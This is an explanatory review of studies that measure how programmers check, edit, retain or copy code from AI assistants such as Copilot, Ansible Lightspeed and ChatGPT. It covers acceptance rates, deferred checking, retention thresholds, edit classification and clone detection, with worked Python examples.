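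Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, decided against using acceptance rate to measure trust because acceptance is a behaviour. Another reason was practical, as earlier work had found that programmers preferred to generate code through chat, where acceptance is harder to determine. Instead, they gave 71 computer science students a trust questionnaire before a lecture on Copilot, after it, and again after a ten-day project in which the students used Copilot to add a feature to a large existing program. They also asked the students to explain any change in their trust.

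Trust rose on average, but after the project the students stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to verify or correct its output. A student can therefore come to trust a tool more while also seeing more need to check it, and an acceptance rate would not show this. The questionnaire records only what students think about checking, not whether they do it.

### Why industry studies use acceptance anyway

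Brown and colleagues wanted a measure of trust that Google could collect at scale without interrupting developers to question them. They argue that accepting a suggestion fits the usual definition of trust because the developer becomes vulnerable to AI-written code in the belief that it will help. Earlier studies of other AI systems had also measured trust by how often people adopted a system's answer as their own. The Google researchers warn that too much trust is risky and say the aim should be an appropriate level.

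The researchers first interviewed 12 developers about what affects their trust, then looked for information on those factors in the logs. Their data covered one million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 developers. They used a regression to estimate how each factor related to the odds of acceptance, which is the chance that a developer accepts a suggestion divided by the chance that she does not.

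The odds of acceptance were 31% higher for developers with "readability" in the suggestion's language, a status that Google grants after reviewing how well a developer's code follows its style rules. They were 21% lower in files that contain tests. A one-standard-deviation increase in the model's quality score was associated with 23% higher odds. That score is the model's estimate of how likely the developer is to accept the suggestion, so the result shows that the model can partly predict acceptance but doesn't show that developers recognise correct code.

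The results for readability and test files are useful to a company deciding where to show suggestions, but they could have several causes. Developers with readability may recognise good code more reliably, which would raise *h*, or the assistant may be better at the kind of code they write, which would raise *q*. In test files, the suggestions may be worse, or developers may examine them more strictly. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the study is correlational, and it has no measure of checking that could separate these explanations.

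The Google study's regression found 7% higher odds of acceptance for people who had been at Google for less than six months than for those who had been there for one to three years. Job level had no significant effect. Shah and colleagues, although they reject acceptance as a measure, cite the study as finding higher acceptance among early-career developers and suggest that this may indicate greater trust. But a newcomer to Google may have years of experience elsewhere, and could accept more suggestions because Google's internal code is unfamiliar.

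Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural measures such as acceptance can be useful for comparing treatments, such as two ways of presenting suggestions, or groups of developers. Comparing treatments is safer if the company assigns developers to them at random. The company can then tell whether a new presentation changed how often developers accept suggestions, but it would need other evidence to know whether they also became better at spotting mistakes. Comparing existing groups, such as newcomers and long-serving staff, is riskier because their checking habits and their work may also differ.

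Acceptance rates may also influence trust. Baltes and colleagues cite a study in which a dashboard showing developers their Copilot acceptance rates helped them adjust their expectations to the tool's ability. That seems reasonable for developers who check suggestions, since their rates depend partly on how often the tool is right. If a developer never checks, her rate would mostly reflect her habit of accepting suggestions.

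## Checking that happens after a suggestion is accepted

The acceptance rate does not measure deferred checking, in which a developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion and examines the code afterwards. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2022) asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label what they had been doing between one log entry and the next, to find out what they did before and after accepting suggestions.

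### How programmers labelled their own sessions

The researchers recruited the 21 programmers through email lists at their own organisation. Eleven had never used Copilot, and 19 of the 21 worked in Python. Each programmer received one of eight tasks designed to fit into 20 minutes, such as filling gaps in a dataset or writing tests for a function. The instructions came as images, which discouraged participants from pasting them into the editor as prompts.

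Within minutes of finishing, each participant opened the recording in a labelling program that had divided it at every log event. One segment might run from when a suggestion appeared until the participant accepted it, and the next until another suggestion appeared. For each segment, the participant chose one of 12 states, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion, testing, or thinking about and verifying a suggestion. The state "deferring thought for later" meant accepting a suggestion without completely verifying it but planning to do so afterwards.

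The participants labelled 3,137 segments in this way. They marked another 353 as "I don't know", mostly because the video was unclear or the segment was too short, and the researchers left these out of the analysis.

Copilot showed 1,024 suggestions during the sessions. Participants accepted 34% of them, with individual rates from 14% to 61%. They spent 22.4% of the average session verifying suggestions, including ones they had already accepted. No other activity took as much time, and writing new code took 14%.

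### What participants did after deferring

Participants used the deferral label 61 times and accepted 98% of the suggestions on screen during that state. This high rate is to be expected because the label's definition already includes accepting the suggestion, so what participants did next is more informative.

| Measure | Deferred suggestions | Suggestions verified before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
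| Mean checking time before acceptance | 3.25 seconds | 3.96 seconds |
| Share checked after acceptance | 53.2%, immediately afterwards | 19% |
| Mean checking time, including later checks | 15.21 seconds | 7.03 seconds |
| Chance that the participant edited the suggestion | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Before pressing Tab, participants spent almost as long on the suggestions they deferred as on the ones they verified. An analyst with only the time between "shown" and "accepted" would struggle to tell the two groups apart. After acceptance, the average checking time for deferred suggestions rises nearly fivefold. A few long checks raise that average, but the median also rises, from about 2 seconds to 6.5.

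Participants did not immediately check the remaining 46.8% of deferred suggestions. They may have returned to them several steps later, perhaps while checking a larger block or running tests, or they may never have looked at them again.

Participants were more likely to edit deferred suggestions, perhaps because they found mistakes when they later read the code, or perhaps because they knew from the start that they were accepting a rough draft. They left nearly half of the deferred suggestions unedited, and the log does not show whether those were correct.

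### Why programmers accept first

Programmers may press Tab to accept a suggestion before checking it, partly because accepted code can be easier to read. Copilot displayed suggestions in a single shade of grey, whereas the editor shows accepted code with syntax highlighting, which gives names, keywords and text different colours.

Another reason to check after accepting is that a single line may not make sense alone. Mozannar and colleagues give an example in which Copilot suggests a Python class for logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, one line at a time. One suggestion ends with an opening bracket, so it is not a complete statement. Several acceptances later, Copilot suggests a line that calls `self.cost()`, a function that does not exist yet. When Copilot suggests that function, it depends on another missing one, `hypothesis()`. The programmer cannot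 tell whether the call to `self.cost()` is right until she has accepted enough of the later lines to see what the function does.

The example also contains a fault that is easier to see once the lines are together. An earlier line stores an empty list in `self.cost`, so the later call `self.cost()` reaches the list instead of the function, and the program stops with an error. Both lines look ordinary in isolation, so a programmer who carefully checked each one before pressing Tab could still miss the conflict. Deferring the check may be better when code arrives in fragments, provided the programmer does go back.

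The data did not support the researchers' expectation that people would defer longer suggestions. Deferred suggestions averaged 76 characters and verified ones averaged 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some programmers accept code they already intend to change. In *Grounded Copilot*, which observed 20 programmers, one participant accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. Others accepted a long suggestion for its control structure (the arrangement of conditions and loops), then deleted the contents and wrote their own.

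### Checking by pattern matching

Some programmers who accept a suggestion quickly have already checked it. In *Grounded Copilot*, participants who knew what they wanted to write often checked suggestions by looking for an expected function name, variable or control structure, which the paper calls pattern matching. They quickly rejected code that lacked what they expected. One participant immediately rejected a suggestion that used a loop because they wanted a recursive function. Another described picturing the code and trusting a suggestion more the closer it came to that picture.

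*Vibe coding* (2025), a study of programming through conversation with an AI, describes experienced programmers scanning generated code in a similar way. One repeatedly glanced at HTML, the code that structures a web page, and could tell from the code where a title would appear, without running the page.

A glance can confirm that code has the expected shape, but it is a weaker check on details. A participant in *Grounded Copilot* accepted a line that followed the right pattern but called a function named `handshake()`. The participant then looked for that function, found that it did not exist, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`. This happened so quickly that it did not seem to interrupt the work.

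Programmers who were unsure how to proceed checked suggestions more deliberately. They read them line by line, ran the code, consulted documentation or relied on tools that detect certain errors automatically. But running code took up a larger share of checking time among programmers who knew what they wanted. The paper suggests that the unsure programmers' code was often too incomplete to run, and that their careful reading took much longer. Both groups usually ran code after it was in the file.

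### How deferral affects acceptance time and acceptance rate

Time to accept therefore understates the time spent checking. For deferred suggestions, about 12 of the 15 seconds of checking came after acceptance. Even for suggestions that participants had verified before accepting, about 3 of the 7 seconds came afterward.

Acceptance rates also overstate how many suggestions programmers endorse, because a deferred suggestion counts as accepted before the programmer has decided whether to keep it. In the study, participants accepted about 350 suggestions, of which at most 61 were deferrals. Removing all 61 would lower the acceptance rate from 34% to about 28%, a noticeable difference, though smaller than some of those produced by counting rules. Mozannar and colleagues recommend instead measuring how many accepted suggestions survive for, say, ten minutes.

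What a programmer is doing when a suggestion appears may matter as much as the suggestion itself. Mozannar and colleagues later used data from the same 21 people to train models to predict acceptance. A model that had only the code and the suggestion was right 61.9% of the time, and adding the programmer's labelled state raised this to 83.6%. But part of the improvement is circular, because participants chose the labels after accepting or rejecting the suggestions, and the deferral label practically implies acceptance.

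### How far the 2022 results reach

The study was small, and 61 deferrals are too few for precise percentages. The researchers set short exercises, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. The lack of maintenance probably weakened the incentive to check the code, although knowing that researchers were recording the session may have strengthened it.

Participants who labelled their own activity knew better than an observer what they had been thinking, but they had to reconstruct it from a video, and two people could mean different things by "verifying". Each segment could also have only one label. If a participant briefly checked an accepted suggestion and then typed new code before the next log event, they were instructed to label the segment as typing, so the labels didn't record the check.

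The results also describe Copilot as it was in August 2022. An assistant that offers complete functions with syntax highlighting would remove both main reasons for deferring checks, but one that writes hundreds of lines at once might create new reasons.

### Newer studies of the same behaviour

Researchers have since reused the 2022 labels, though mostly for other questions. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (2025) proposes a study that would combine the labels, including the one for deferral, with physiological measurements, but it reports no results.

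*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* comes closest to a follow-up. In it, 76 participants labelled their own recordings, using a program that builds on the one from 2022. The share of time intervals labelled as running code was about 10 percentage points higher for participants with AI assistants than for those without, and the share labelled as reading was about 15 points lower. In the Python task, participants with assistants often pasted AI-written code into the file, ran it as a quick check and moved on if it seemed to work, without trying to understand it.

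This check missed many mistakes. Of the 31 people who did the Python task with AI, 22 finished every step, but only 8 got every step right. The 25-minute limit encouraged haste, and the researchers assigned people to the two groups according to their experience with AI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the assistant. The results do show that people can check code after accepting it and still leave serious mistakes in it.

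Scientists who program describe a similar preference for running code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 52.8% of the survey accounts mentioned running the code, 19.4% mentioned reading it and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. An account could mention more than one method, and running the code could mean only seeing that it produced no errors.

The share of time that developers spend on checking depends heavily on the setting and on what counts as checking. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 developers real work on projects they knew well and labelled their screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. When the developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output, compared with 22.4% in the 2022 study. But the researchers labelled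 testing and debugging separately, and the developers did not have to use AI even when it was allowed, so the lower figure is weak evidence that they checked less of the code they accepted.

The difference between accepting code and approving of it is even clearer with coding agents. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2022 labels to study 19 professional developers who used the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, on 33 open issues. The developers read the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code. They rejected changes only 10% of the time, yet in 52% of their requests for code they asked the agent to refine something it had already written. They generally kept imperfect code and worked on it, as some participants in *Grounded Copilot* did with long completions. Because the developers talked aloud as they worked, the researchers did not analyse how long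 each activity took, so the study has no figure to compare with the 15 seconds of checking in 2022.

Asking an agent to check code is also different from checking it oneself. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers and labelled watching the agent, reviewing its output and running tests from the command line as separate activities. Nearly 30% of one developer's prompts asked the agent to verify its work, but the developer said, "I didn't really look at any files," and could not explain the code, which passed 112 of 136 tests. The researchers caution that recordings do not prove attention either, since a person can leave a file open while looking elsewhere.

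Programmers may understand code better if they go back to it after accepting it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) observed 15 graduate students who used Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar program, then tested how well they understood it. Students in the higher-scoring half moved from writing code (typing it, or accepting or pasting Copilot's) to viewing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times in the lower-scoring half.

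The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring students. So in this group, time spent looking at a suggestion before accepting it was a poor sign of understanding. Better programmers may simply be more inclined to revisit their code. The test also measured knowledge of the program, not whether students had caught mistakes in what they accepted.

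## Edits and retention in the minutes after acceptance

Retention measures whether accepted code is still in the editor seconds, minutes or hours later. It could reveal some of the checking that an acceptance rate misses, since programmers more often edit the suggestions they put off checking. But it is hard to interpret, because programmers edit code for many reasons and leave both good and bad code alone.

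### How software measures retention

Software that measures retention usually works in four steps:

1. It stores the accepted text and its position in the file.
2. After a delay, it finds the same region again, which may have moved because the developer added or removed lines above it.
3. It compares the region's current contents with the stored text.
4. It counts the suggestion as retained if the difference is below a threshold.

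Copilot's 2022 telemetry used two thresholds, identical text ("unchanged") and an edit distance under 33% ("mostly unchanged"). Ziegler and colleagues included the looser one because a long completion that needs a few edits can still be useful. The averages across users were:

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 120 seconds | 56% | 80% |
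| 300 seconds | 51% | 77% |
| 600 seconds | 46% | 76% |

Users altered 36% of accepted completions within half a minute, but only another 18% over the next nine and a half minutes. At ten minutes, the retention rate is 46% if only unaltered completions count as retained, or 76% if the roughly 30% with small edits also count.

Tools differ in how they find the region. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a 2025 change to the VS Code source code, tracks every later edit to the file. If the developer adds a line above the accepted code, the software shifts the stored position down. It reports the number of accepted and retained characters (ARC) after the same four delays as Copilot, and again after 900 seconds. It also reports the number of characters originally accepted and applies no threshold, so analysts can set their own. GitHub uses ARC, among other measures, to judge new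 completion models.

Researchers who work only from saved copies of a file must search them for the accepted code. For *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) used a VS Code extension that saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. They matched copies of the same file by its opening lines, then used diffs between successive copies to follow the accepted lines. Their software detected 94.7% of the edits in 125 examples that they had worked through by hand. To avoid following the wrong code, they discarded versions that no longer resembled the original, unless the developer had removed the accepted code completely. This filter probably makes heavy rewriting look rarer than it is.

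Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, cut each accepted piece of code into overlapping 20-character strings and calculated what share of them appeared in the file at the end of the task. Because this method does not track positions, it can recognise code that the developer has moved within the file. But it is very sensitive to small edits, since one changed character can break up to 20 strings.

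### Strong acceptance in Ansible Lightspeed

Ansible is a language for automating IT administration, and Ansible Lightspeed is a completion service for it from Red Hat and IBM. The user describes a task in a few words, and the service suggests the code, about six lines on average. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, analysed its use from April 2023 to May 2024. They looked at 62,099 suggestions to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day. These users accepted 40,938 suggestions, or 65.9%, and then treated them as follows:

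| What the user did after accepting | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Made no edits | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Edited less than half but changed the module | 306 | 0.7% |
| Edited half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted the suggestion | 7,436 | 18.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues propose a "strong acceptance rate" that counts only the first two rows, which gives 30,483 of 62,099 suggestions, or 49.1%. Deletions account for 12 of the 17 percentage points between the two rates, and edits of 50% or more account for about 4. Changing the 50% threshold would therefore affect the rate less than counting deleted code would.

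The researchers compared the accepted and later versions by splitting both into lines and using SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library. It finds the longest run of matching lines, then repeats the search in the text before and after that run. The library's usual similarity score is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching lines and *T* is the total number of lines in both versions. If a user changes one line of a six-line task, the score is 2 × 5 / 12, or 83%. The score is the same whether the user corrects one character in that line or rewrites all of it.

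The strong acceptance rate partly makes up for this by counting a suggestion as rejected if the user changes the module name, however small the edit. The module is the action that an Ansible task performs, and the settings below it depend on which module is used.

This rule also applies to harmless edits. Users edited the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of these they only replaced the full name, such as `ansible.builtin.debug`, with the short form, `debug`. The suggested module was correct, and often the user changed little or nothing else. The effect on the overall rate is small, since counting all 306 suggestions in the table's third row as accepted would raise it only to 49.6%.

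### Three edits to one function

A shop takes $10 off orders of $100 or more and then adds 20% tax. Suppose a developer accepts this function:

```python
def charge(p):
    if p > 100:
        p = p - 10
    p = p + p * 0.2
    p = round(p, 2)
    return p
```

The function wrongly gives no discount on an order of exactly $100. One developer renames `p` to `price` in all ten places and misses the mistake. Another corrects it by changing `>` to `>=`. A third deletes the function.

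The original has 102 characters, including spaces and line breaks. Renaming the variable is a cosmetic change, but it adds four characters in each of ten places, so its edit distance is 40. The bug fix has an edit distance of 1. If Copilot's percentage is the edit distance divided by the original length, the renamed function has changed by 39% and fails the 33% test, while the corrected function has changed by 1% and passes.

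This result depends on the denominator in the edit distance calculation. Some versions divide by the length of the longer text, which is 142 characters after the renaming. The change is then 28%, so the renamed function also falls within the 33% limit. Ziegler and colleagues give the limit but don't say which denominator they used.

Liang and colleagues separate what the developer removed from what she added. They calculate the share of the original that remains as

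1 − (characters removed + characters replaced) / original length

and the developer's contribution as the characters added divided by the final length. Renaming `p` to `price` removes nothing, so 100% of the original remains and 28% of the final text is new. The correction also leaves 100% of the original. With the 20-character strings, by contrast, the renamed function appears to have vanished, because every such string in the original contains at least one `p` that the renaming alters.

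| Edit | Edit distance | Distance / original length | Original characters remaining | 20-character strings remaining | Syntax tree, ignoring names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `p` to `price` | 40 | 39% | 100% | 0% | No change |
| Change `>` to `>=` | 1 | 1% | 100% | 77% | One comparison changed |
| Delete the function | 102 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Everything removed |

The column for 20-character strings, which leaves spaces and line breaks as they are, helps explain why Davalos and Zhang's results look so different from Copilot's. In data from programmers doing short laboratory tasks, they found that 13.7% of accepted completions were intact at the end of the task, and they classified 62.2% as discarded. Some of the discarded code may only have had its variables renamed. They also included only pieces of at least 40 characters, which have more places to edit than short completions do.

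Edit distance can also count tokens, such as names, numbers and operators, instead of characters. The renaming then changes 10 tokens and the correction changes 1, so the gap is narrower but the renaming still has the larger distance. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021) used this measure in a study of an earlier code generator. The generated snippets that participants chose had a mean edit distance of 5.2 tokens and a median of 1. For snippets from a search engine for existing code, the mean was 13.2 and the median was 0. Participants therefore left at least half of the search-engine snippets they chose unchanged, but rewrote a few heavily enough to raise the mean above that of the generated snippets.

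A syntax tree better separates cosmetic changes from changes in behaviour. It represents code by its structure, so the second line of `charge` becomes a condition containing a comparison between a variable and the number 100. Spaces and line breaks mostly disappear. If the software also replaces each variable name with a neutral label, the renamed function has the same tree as the original, while the corrected function differs in one comparison. Sahoo and colleagues similarly converted Ansible code into structured objects, which let them tell a change of module from a change to one of its settings.

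A syntax tree does not show whether an edit improved the code. If the shop's rule had been "more than $100", changing `>` to `>=` would introduce a bug, yet the difference between the trees would be the same. Code that a developer is still editing may also be missing a bracket or contain half a statement, and an ordinary parser cannot build a complete tree from it.

### Why developers edit accepted code

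The main recent attempt to classify these edits is by Liang and colleagues. They followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers, written by models from 2024 and early 2025. After working out categories by hand, they had an AI model sort the later versions of each completion:

- 56% changed what the code does, for example by adding a method or changing its logic.
- 14% improved its quality, for example by fixing a syntax error or adding a comment.
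- 10% customised it, for example by changing the variable `output` to `output_list`.
- 9% removed it.

The percentages refer to saved versions, so a completion that a developer reworked many times counts many times. The AI model's labels agreed with human raters' in 94% of a sample of 120 edits. But the model was instructed to choose the first category when a line was ambiguous, which may have inflated the 56%.

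These categories describe what changed, but the reason for an edit is better evidence of checking. Adding a missing bracket and adding a comment both count as better quality, although only the first repairs a fault. Correcting the discount in `charge` and adding a new kind of discount would both count as a change in what the code does.

Repairs are the best evidence of checking because someone, or some tool, must have noticed a fault. The developer may have read the code closely, she may have run it and seen an error, or the editor may have underlined a missing bracket for her. A repair shows only that she found that fault, and she may not have checked the logic two lines below.

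Developers also edit correct code. Most of the small edits in Ansible Lightspeed changed only values, such as variable names, numbers and text, which the service could hardly have predicted from a short description. Such an edit shows that the user read at least the part she changed, but she may have planned the change before pressing Tab, and she can replace a file name without understanding the code around it.

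Edits for style can involve even less reading. A developer who renames `p` to `price` probably noticed that `p` is a poor name, but an editor's rename command changes all ten uses at once, so she may have looked at only one. Or she may have read the whole function and still missed the mistake in the discount.

A developer may edit or delete code that she has checked and found correct because her plans have changed. She may decide that the shop needs a different discount, or that another part of the program should calculate it. Sahoo and colleagues say they cannot tell why users deleted accepted suggestions, but they suggest two possible reasons. Users may have found the grey text hard to review, accepted it and then rejected it after a closer look. Or they may have been trying out different task descriptions and discarding the results. The first explanation would mean that users deferred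 checking until after they accepted the code, while the second might involve only a glance at it.

Liang and colleagues report that developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and that 21% of first edits removed the completion. On average, removals came 24 minutes after acceptance, quality improvements after 28, customisation after 49 and changes in behaviour after 59. The researchers conclude that developers first decide whether to keep the code, then fix errors, adapt it and finally change what it does.

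That order is plausible, but the averages don't establish it because they combine different completions. Developers may remove some completions early and extend others an hour later, without taking any single completion through all four stages. Of the edits that followed an initial customisation, 23% were removals, so some developers also tried to make the code work before giving up.

In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) recorded what Google's developers did next after accepting a change from Transform Code, a feature that rewrites selected code on request. The most common action was deleting text (32.9%), followed by typing (28.7%) and making another request (11.9%). The researchers interpret the deletions and typing as refinement of the accepted code. A new request might mean that the first result was poor, or that the developer had moved on to something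 else, such as adding documentation to a finished function. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reliably determine intent without asking the developers.

Their percentages also cover only cases where the developer did something in the same part of the code within ten minutes. Liang and colleagues cite the study as showing that developers directly edited accepted code 62% of the time, but that is probably too high as a share of all accepted changes, because the total leaves out those the developer did not touch again in that time.

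### Accepted code that nobody edits

Many of the 60.6% of accepted suggestions with no edits probably matched what users needed, but Sahoo and colleagues assume that all of them did. A user who reads and tests a suggestion and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who accepts it and never looks at it again. The same record also results when a user checks the code but misses a mistake, as programmers did with about half of the wrong assertions in the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues.

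Two developers might each accept 100 suggestions, of which 15 are wrong. One checks them all, repairs 12 of the wrong ones and leaves the other 88 unchanged, including 3 that are wrong. The other checks none of them but renames variables in 12 to match the rest of his file. He also leaves 88 unchanged, so their retention rates are identical, but all 15 mistakes remain in his code. His edits would even change more characters than hers if most of her repairs were as small as the one in `charge`.

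High retention can mean that the suggestions were good or that developers did little checking. Low retention is no easier to interpret, because a developer who uses suggestions as rough templates may edit nearly all of them whether or not she checks the parts she keeps.

Davalos and Zhang found the same ambiguity when they compared code with prose. People who wrote stories and essays with an AI model kept 92.8% of its characters in the final document. Retention may be lower for code because programmers can run it and see it fail, which forces them to go back to it, while an essay has no equivalent test. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted surviving characters in prose but only fully intact passages in code. They add that the writers had actively chosen short suggestions, so high retention could also reflect good judgement about what to accept.

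### Where the measurements go wrong

Retention can change for reasons unrelated to the developer's opinion of the code. If she cuts the function `charge` from one file and pastes it into another, software that tracks positions in the first file will record a deletion, even though the function is intact. In the Google logs, cutting text was the next action in 5.1% of cases.

Formatters, which are programs that adjust the layout of code, cause a similar problem. They often run automatically when the developer saves the file. Changing the indentation of `charge` from four spaces to two removes 12 characters, so the edit distance is 12 times that of the bug fix. The function would no longer count as unchanged, even if the developer had not read any of it. Google's logs mark edits made by a formatter, so analysts can exclude them.

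AI tools can also edit code that the developer has already accepted. If she asks an agent to add error handling to the whole file, it may rewrite `charge` before she has looked at it. Microsoft's software separates changes by the user, the editor, AI tools and outside programs, and reports how many characters in a file came from each. But its report on a particular completion gives only the number of characters left, so an analyst who sees retention fall from 102 characters to 20 cannot tell from that report whether a person or a tool removed the rest.

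Microsoft's software cancels the remaining reports on a completion when the editor stops tracking the document, which can happen after the developer closes the file. Developers who accept a suggestion, finish quickly and close the file may therefore be missing from the later measurements, and they may differ from those who keep working. A file's contents can also change all at once when the developer switches to another branch, a parallel version of the project. The software marks these cases, and according to a comment in its code, analysts should probably ignore them.

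The length of the window is also largely arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues concede that it is unclear how long to wait, so they tried four delays. Microsoft added a fifth, at 15 minutes, because an older service responded slowly, according to the comment beside it. Liang and colleagues could follow completions for a median of about 50 minutes, so a ten-minute window would miss many later edits.

A short window can also count code as retained only because nobody was there to change it. If a developer accepts `charge` and goes straight to a meeting, the function will be unchanged at all four of Copilot's delays. A longer window gives her time to come back and test it, but the shop may also change its rules in that time. If someone raised the limit from $100 to $150 the next day, retention would fall even if the original code had been correct.

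## Copying chatbot and forum code without changing it

Software can measure retention only for code it logged as accepted. When a developer copies code from ChatGPT in a browser or from an answer on the programming forum Stack Overflow, the editor treats it as an ordinary paste. The editor has no record of what the developer saw or rejected, so the code isn't counted in the acceptance rate.

Researchers study copying from chatbots and forums partly because verbatim copying, or adding code to a project unchanged, can suggest that nobody checked the code, although developers can also check code without changing it. Verbatim copying seems to be uncommon among developers who say they used ChatGPT. Ogenrwot and Businge (2025) found in *PatchTrack* that pull requests using some of ChatGPT's code included a median of 25% of it. That figure depends on how they identified copied code.

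### Copy buttons and pastes

Copilot's chat panel is a partial exception, because its Copy button leaves a record. Until April 2026, GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot metrics* reported copies separately from insertions into a file. The sample record on that page has 16 copies and 12 insertions from 45 chats. GitHub's current reports combine the two in one acceptance count.

To study copying from other chatbots and from forums, analysts have to rely on pastes. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, studied two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains editors. They counted a paste as external if no copy inside the editor came before it. Among the 400 people who used JetBrains's AI assistant, the monthly number of external pastes grew by about one each month, compared with 0.4 among the 400 who never used it. The logs do not record where the text came from, which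 could be a chatbot, a forum, a manual or an email. The researchers checked only for use of JetBrains's assistant, so people in the second group may have used ChatGPT in a browser.

The order of logged events can help narrow down where inserted code came from. *CodeWatcher* (2025) describes a logging tool that records when a programmer leaves the editor, comes back and pastes something. The tool's "insertion" event covers both code from outside and accepted suggestions of more than three characters, so an analyst needs the neighbouring events to tell them apart.

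Some teaching tools record more about where pasted code came from. The editor in *PasteTrace* (2025) hides invisible characters in code that a student copies, and logs any paste without them as coming from outside. Email programs strip these characters out, so the editor also logs code that a student emails to herself as coming from outside. *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (2026) presents a tool that distinguishes pastes from the same editor, from another tab and from outside the program. The tool also estimates how much code was present when the student first ran it, which records one form of checking.

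Tracking what developers do with code after they paste it is also difficult. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) used Google logs that did not record whether an edit came from typing, pasting or completion, so it relied on rules to identify likely pastes. Developers later edited the pasted code in 72% of cases and left it alone in 28%. The 28% covers pastes of every kind, including code from elsewhere in the same file, so it does not measure verbatim copying from chatbots. The study also stopped following a paste at the first unrelated edit outside it, so a developer who fixed another function before correcting the pasted code would count as having left it alone.

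### Matching code against known snippets

A clone detector is software that looks for similar pieces of code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) sets out the usual four types of clone:

- Type 1 clones are identical except for spaces, layout and comments.
- Type 2 clones have the same structure but different names or values.
- Type 3 clones also have some statements added, removed or changed.
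- Type 4 clones do the same job with different code.

Only Type 1 counts as verbatim copying. Suppose a chatbot gives a developer this function, which reads a program's settings from a file in JSON, a common data format:

```python
import json

def load_settings(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
    return data
```

A simple detector removes blank lines and indentation, then counts how many of the five remaining lines appear in a project. If the developer pastes the function unchanged, all five match. If she renames `path` to `filename` and `data` to `settings`, only `import json` still matches.

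Another programmer, who has never seen the snippet, writes this:

```python
import json

def read_users(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
    return [u["name"] for u in data]
```

Three of the snippet's five lines appear in his code because they are a standard way to open a file and load JSON. He therefore scores higher than the developer who copied the function and renamed two variables.

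A detector can find renamed copies by replacing every name with the same placeholder. All five lines of the renamed copy then match, but so do four lines of the independent code, because `def read_users(path):` and `def load_settings(path):` now look the same.

| Code in the project | Exact lines matched | Lines matched with names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Copied, two variables renamed | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
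| Written independently | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Requiring a longer match excludes many idioms, but also short snippets. Das, Mondal and Roy (2024), in *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*, set a minimum of 50 tokens. The chatbot's snippet has only 26 tokens, so their detector would have missed an exact copy of it.

Matching also requires a copy of the original. A forum answer is public and usually stays in place, whereas a chatbot writes new code for each request. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) compared open-source code that detectors had judged likely to be AI-written with GPTCloneBench, a fixed collection that includes GPT-written code. In some projects none of this code matched, and in others the matching share was mostly below 1% and never above 3.09%. The paper suggests that developers may not use GPT's output directly,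 but a fixed collection would lack nearly all the answers those developers had received, so few matches would appear even if they had copied every one.

### Studies of shared ChatGPT conversations

Researchers can find the original version of some chatbot code in shared conversations. Since May 2023, ChatGPT users have been able to create a public link to a conversation, and some developers put these links in their projects. *DevGPT* (2023) is a collection of such conversations, gathered from GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News between July and October 2023. Researchers can search a project for code from the conversations it links to.

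Ogenrwot and Businge extended the collection to August 2024 and examined 285 merged pull requests. ChatGPT had provided code in 179 of them, and the researchers' software found some of that code in 116 of those 179 (65%). They chose the loosest matching rule because it agreed best with their own reading of 230 pull requests, although generic lines sometimes caused false matches. The strictest rule they tried would have found matches in 38 (21%).

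They also read 89 of the pull requests that used ChatGPT's code and classified only 3 as direct use with little or no change. More often, developers refined the code over several rounds (26 cases), adapted it to the project (19) or took the parts they needed (18).

A figure as low as the 25% median can result from developers leaving code out rather than rewriting it. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a 31-line program for removing leading spaces from text, and the developer needed only its helper function. Seven lines went into the project, which Ogenrwot and Businge count as 22.6%. The figure would be the same if the developer had copied those seven lines exactly.

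Das and colleagues looked instead at GitHub issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. Of 360 issues that linked to a ChatGPT conversation and led to code changes, developers used ChatGPT's code in 46 and left it unchanged in 21. Those 21 are 5.8% of all the issues and 46% of the cases where developers used the code. About 70% of those cases involved refactoring, in which ChatGPT reorganised or documented code that the developer already had, so some of the matching text may have been the developer's own.

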